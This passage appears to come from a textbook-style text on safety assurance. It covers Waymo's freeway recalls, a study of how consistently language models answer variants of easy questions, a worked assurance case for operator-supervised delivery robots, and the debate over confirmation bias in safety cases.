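One of the two recalls concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no final remedy at the end of November. The other concerns junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), this second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo completed the fix for this recall on 6 November.

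#### What the average hides

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, so its count of injury crashes does not include them. But a car that drives at speed past people working on foot creates a serious risk even if it hits no one.

An average over all roads can also hide poor performance on one type of road. In an invented example, a fleet drives 95 million miles on city streets and 5 million on freeways. Over the same miles, human drivers would have had 380 injury crashes on city streets and five on freeways. The fleet has 57 on city streets and ten on freeways, so its freeway crash rate is twice that of human drivers. Overall, it still has 83% fewer injury crashes, 67 compared with 385.

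The rate at which cars enter closed lanes is more usefully measured per closure encountered than per mile, since mileage is of very little use here. If the cars encountered 300 independent closures without entering one, that would support an entry rate below 1%. The three cars near Burlingame entered the same closure, so they count as roughly one software failure. The incident also suggests a simple safeguard, which is to close a stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as one car has entered a closed lane there.

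California made a sensible decision in banning the cars from freeways and leaving them on city streets. The ban is compatible with the cars' average record, which is good evidence that they reduce injuries where they mostly drive. Some passengers will now travel on freeways with human drivers, who also crash. But two rounds of changes had failed, nobody had an established fix, and the people at risk were road workers who had not chosen to ride in the cars.

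Such a restriction resembles runtime assurance for a whole fleet, since it works before anyone understands the cause. Waymo also used one for flooded roads earlier in 2026. NHTSA recorded that, as an interim remedy, the company tightened weather limits and updated maps while it worked on a permanent one. A ban on freeway driving is easier to enforce than a ban on driving on flooded roads, because a car can always detect whether it is on a freeway.

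Waymo will face the problem of evidence again when it tries to get the restriction lifted. It has to show that its correction works, but it cannot collect driverless miles on the freeways in question, so it will have to rely on closed tracks, simulation and recordings of closures that human drivers have passed.

### Right once or right every time

Test scores for language models hide failures in a similar way, because they usually report how often a model is right on a single attempt. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often models are right on every attempt. These Google researchers wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 families of four close variants. One question is how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

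Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers the researchers calculated the chance that four attempts at each of the four variants, 16 in all, would all be correct. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, it scores 83% by the usual measure, but the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is 33%.

The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but they averaged 85.8% when all 16 attempts had to be right. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single attempts and by 29.4 points when all 16 had to be right.

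If errors were spread evenly and independently, GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% would give a score of 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. Its actual score was 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions they never answered correctly and half from those they answered inconsistently. Repeating the same questions reveals inconsistency, but new questions are needed to find other problems that a model consistently gets wrong.

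A model's success on one variant of a question gives little assurance that it will succeed on the others. When one of the best 12 models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on exactly one question and answered the other three correctly all six times. This is direct evidence against assuming that a system will behave well between two points where it passed. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. An engineer who adds a second model to check the first may therefore get much less protection than from two independent checks.

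The results overstate how often these models fail at simple tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. People answered only 90.8% of the original questions, one per family, correctly, even though the researchers had removed those that people found hard. But even a small error rate adds up over any long task. An agent that completes each step correctly 99% of the time has only about a 61% chance of getting through 50 steps without an error, unless something catches its mistakes.

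Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. This is a reason for caution about using such a model as the monitor in a runtime assurance system, where its main task would be accurate visual perception.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A release decision has to combine proofs, simulations, human trials and road miles, because none is sufficient alone. An assurance case brings them together in a written argument. It states a claim about safety for a particular use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each. A good case also lists any remaining doubts. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater pipe-inspection vehicle whose developers broke down its mission in this way using Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links claims to their support.

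Suppose a company wants to run delivery robots in one town by day, with a remote operator who approves each road crossing. The main claim is that the robots injure someone in fewer than one crossing in a million. Demonstrating this directly would take 3 million crossings, so before release the company has to argue from the parts:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A robot never enters a road without approval | Model checking of the approval software, and 3,000 test approaches without a failure | The robot's map may lack a new road |
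| Operators refuse 99% of unsafe crossings | Hazards planted among recorded scenes, at the workload of the busiest hour | Operators who expect planted hazards look harder |
| If an operator wrongly approves, the robot's monitor stops it 98% of the time | False approvals in simulation and on a closed road | The monitor and the operator may rely on the same camera |
| A robot that loses its connection clears the road | Tests that cut the connection at each stage of a crossing | Another robot may be blocking the kerb |

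The argument then needs numbers that connect these claims. If one crossing in 500 would be unsafe, operators miss 1% of those and the monitor misses 2% of the unsafe crossings they approve, the robots enter unsafely in 0.4 crossings per million. The main claim holds even if every such entry injures someone.

This result may not hold if the doubt about the camera is justified. Suppose that low sun affects one unsafe crossing in 200, and that in those crossings operators miss half the hazards and the monitor misses 60%. Their overall miss rates can still be 1% and 2%, so testing each separately would give the same results as before. But the two now tend to fail together, and unsafe entries rise to about 3.3 per million. The company could fit a second sensor, or keep the robots off the roads when the sun is low.

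#### The objection about confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, whose hazard analysis method appeared earlier, has argued that assurance cases invite confirmation bias. People trying to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and they tend to accept weak support for a conclusion they already hold. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway and had missed serious dangers in its design.

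Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who favour assurance cases, answer that the case itself should include the search for faults. In their method, reviewers write down "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and the developer has to refute each one with evidence or change the claim. In the robot example, one defeater is "the monitor and the operator may rely on the same camera", and the developer would have to run a test in low sun to refute it.

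This is a good answer to the objection that assurance cases are bound to be one-sided, but it works only if somebody has a reason to find defeaters. The developer's own staff usually want the product released. An outside team paid to find faults would be more convincing, though it can still list only the doubts it thinks of.

A case can also protect against wishful thinking after release if it states in advance what would prove it wrong. Waymo's June fix supported a claim that its cars would stay out of closed freeway lanes. If the company had committed to taking them off freeways the first time one entered a closed lane after the fix, they would have been off the freeways before three of them drove into the closure near Burlingame.
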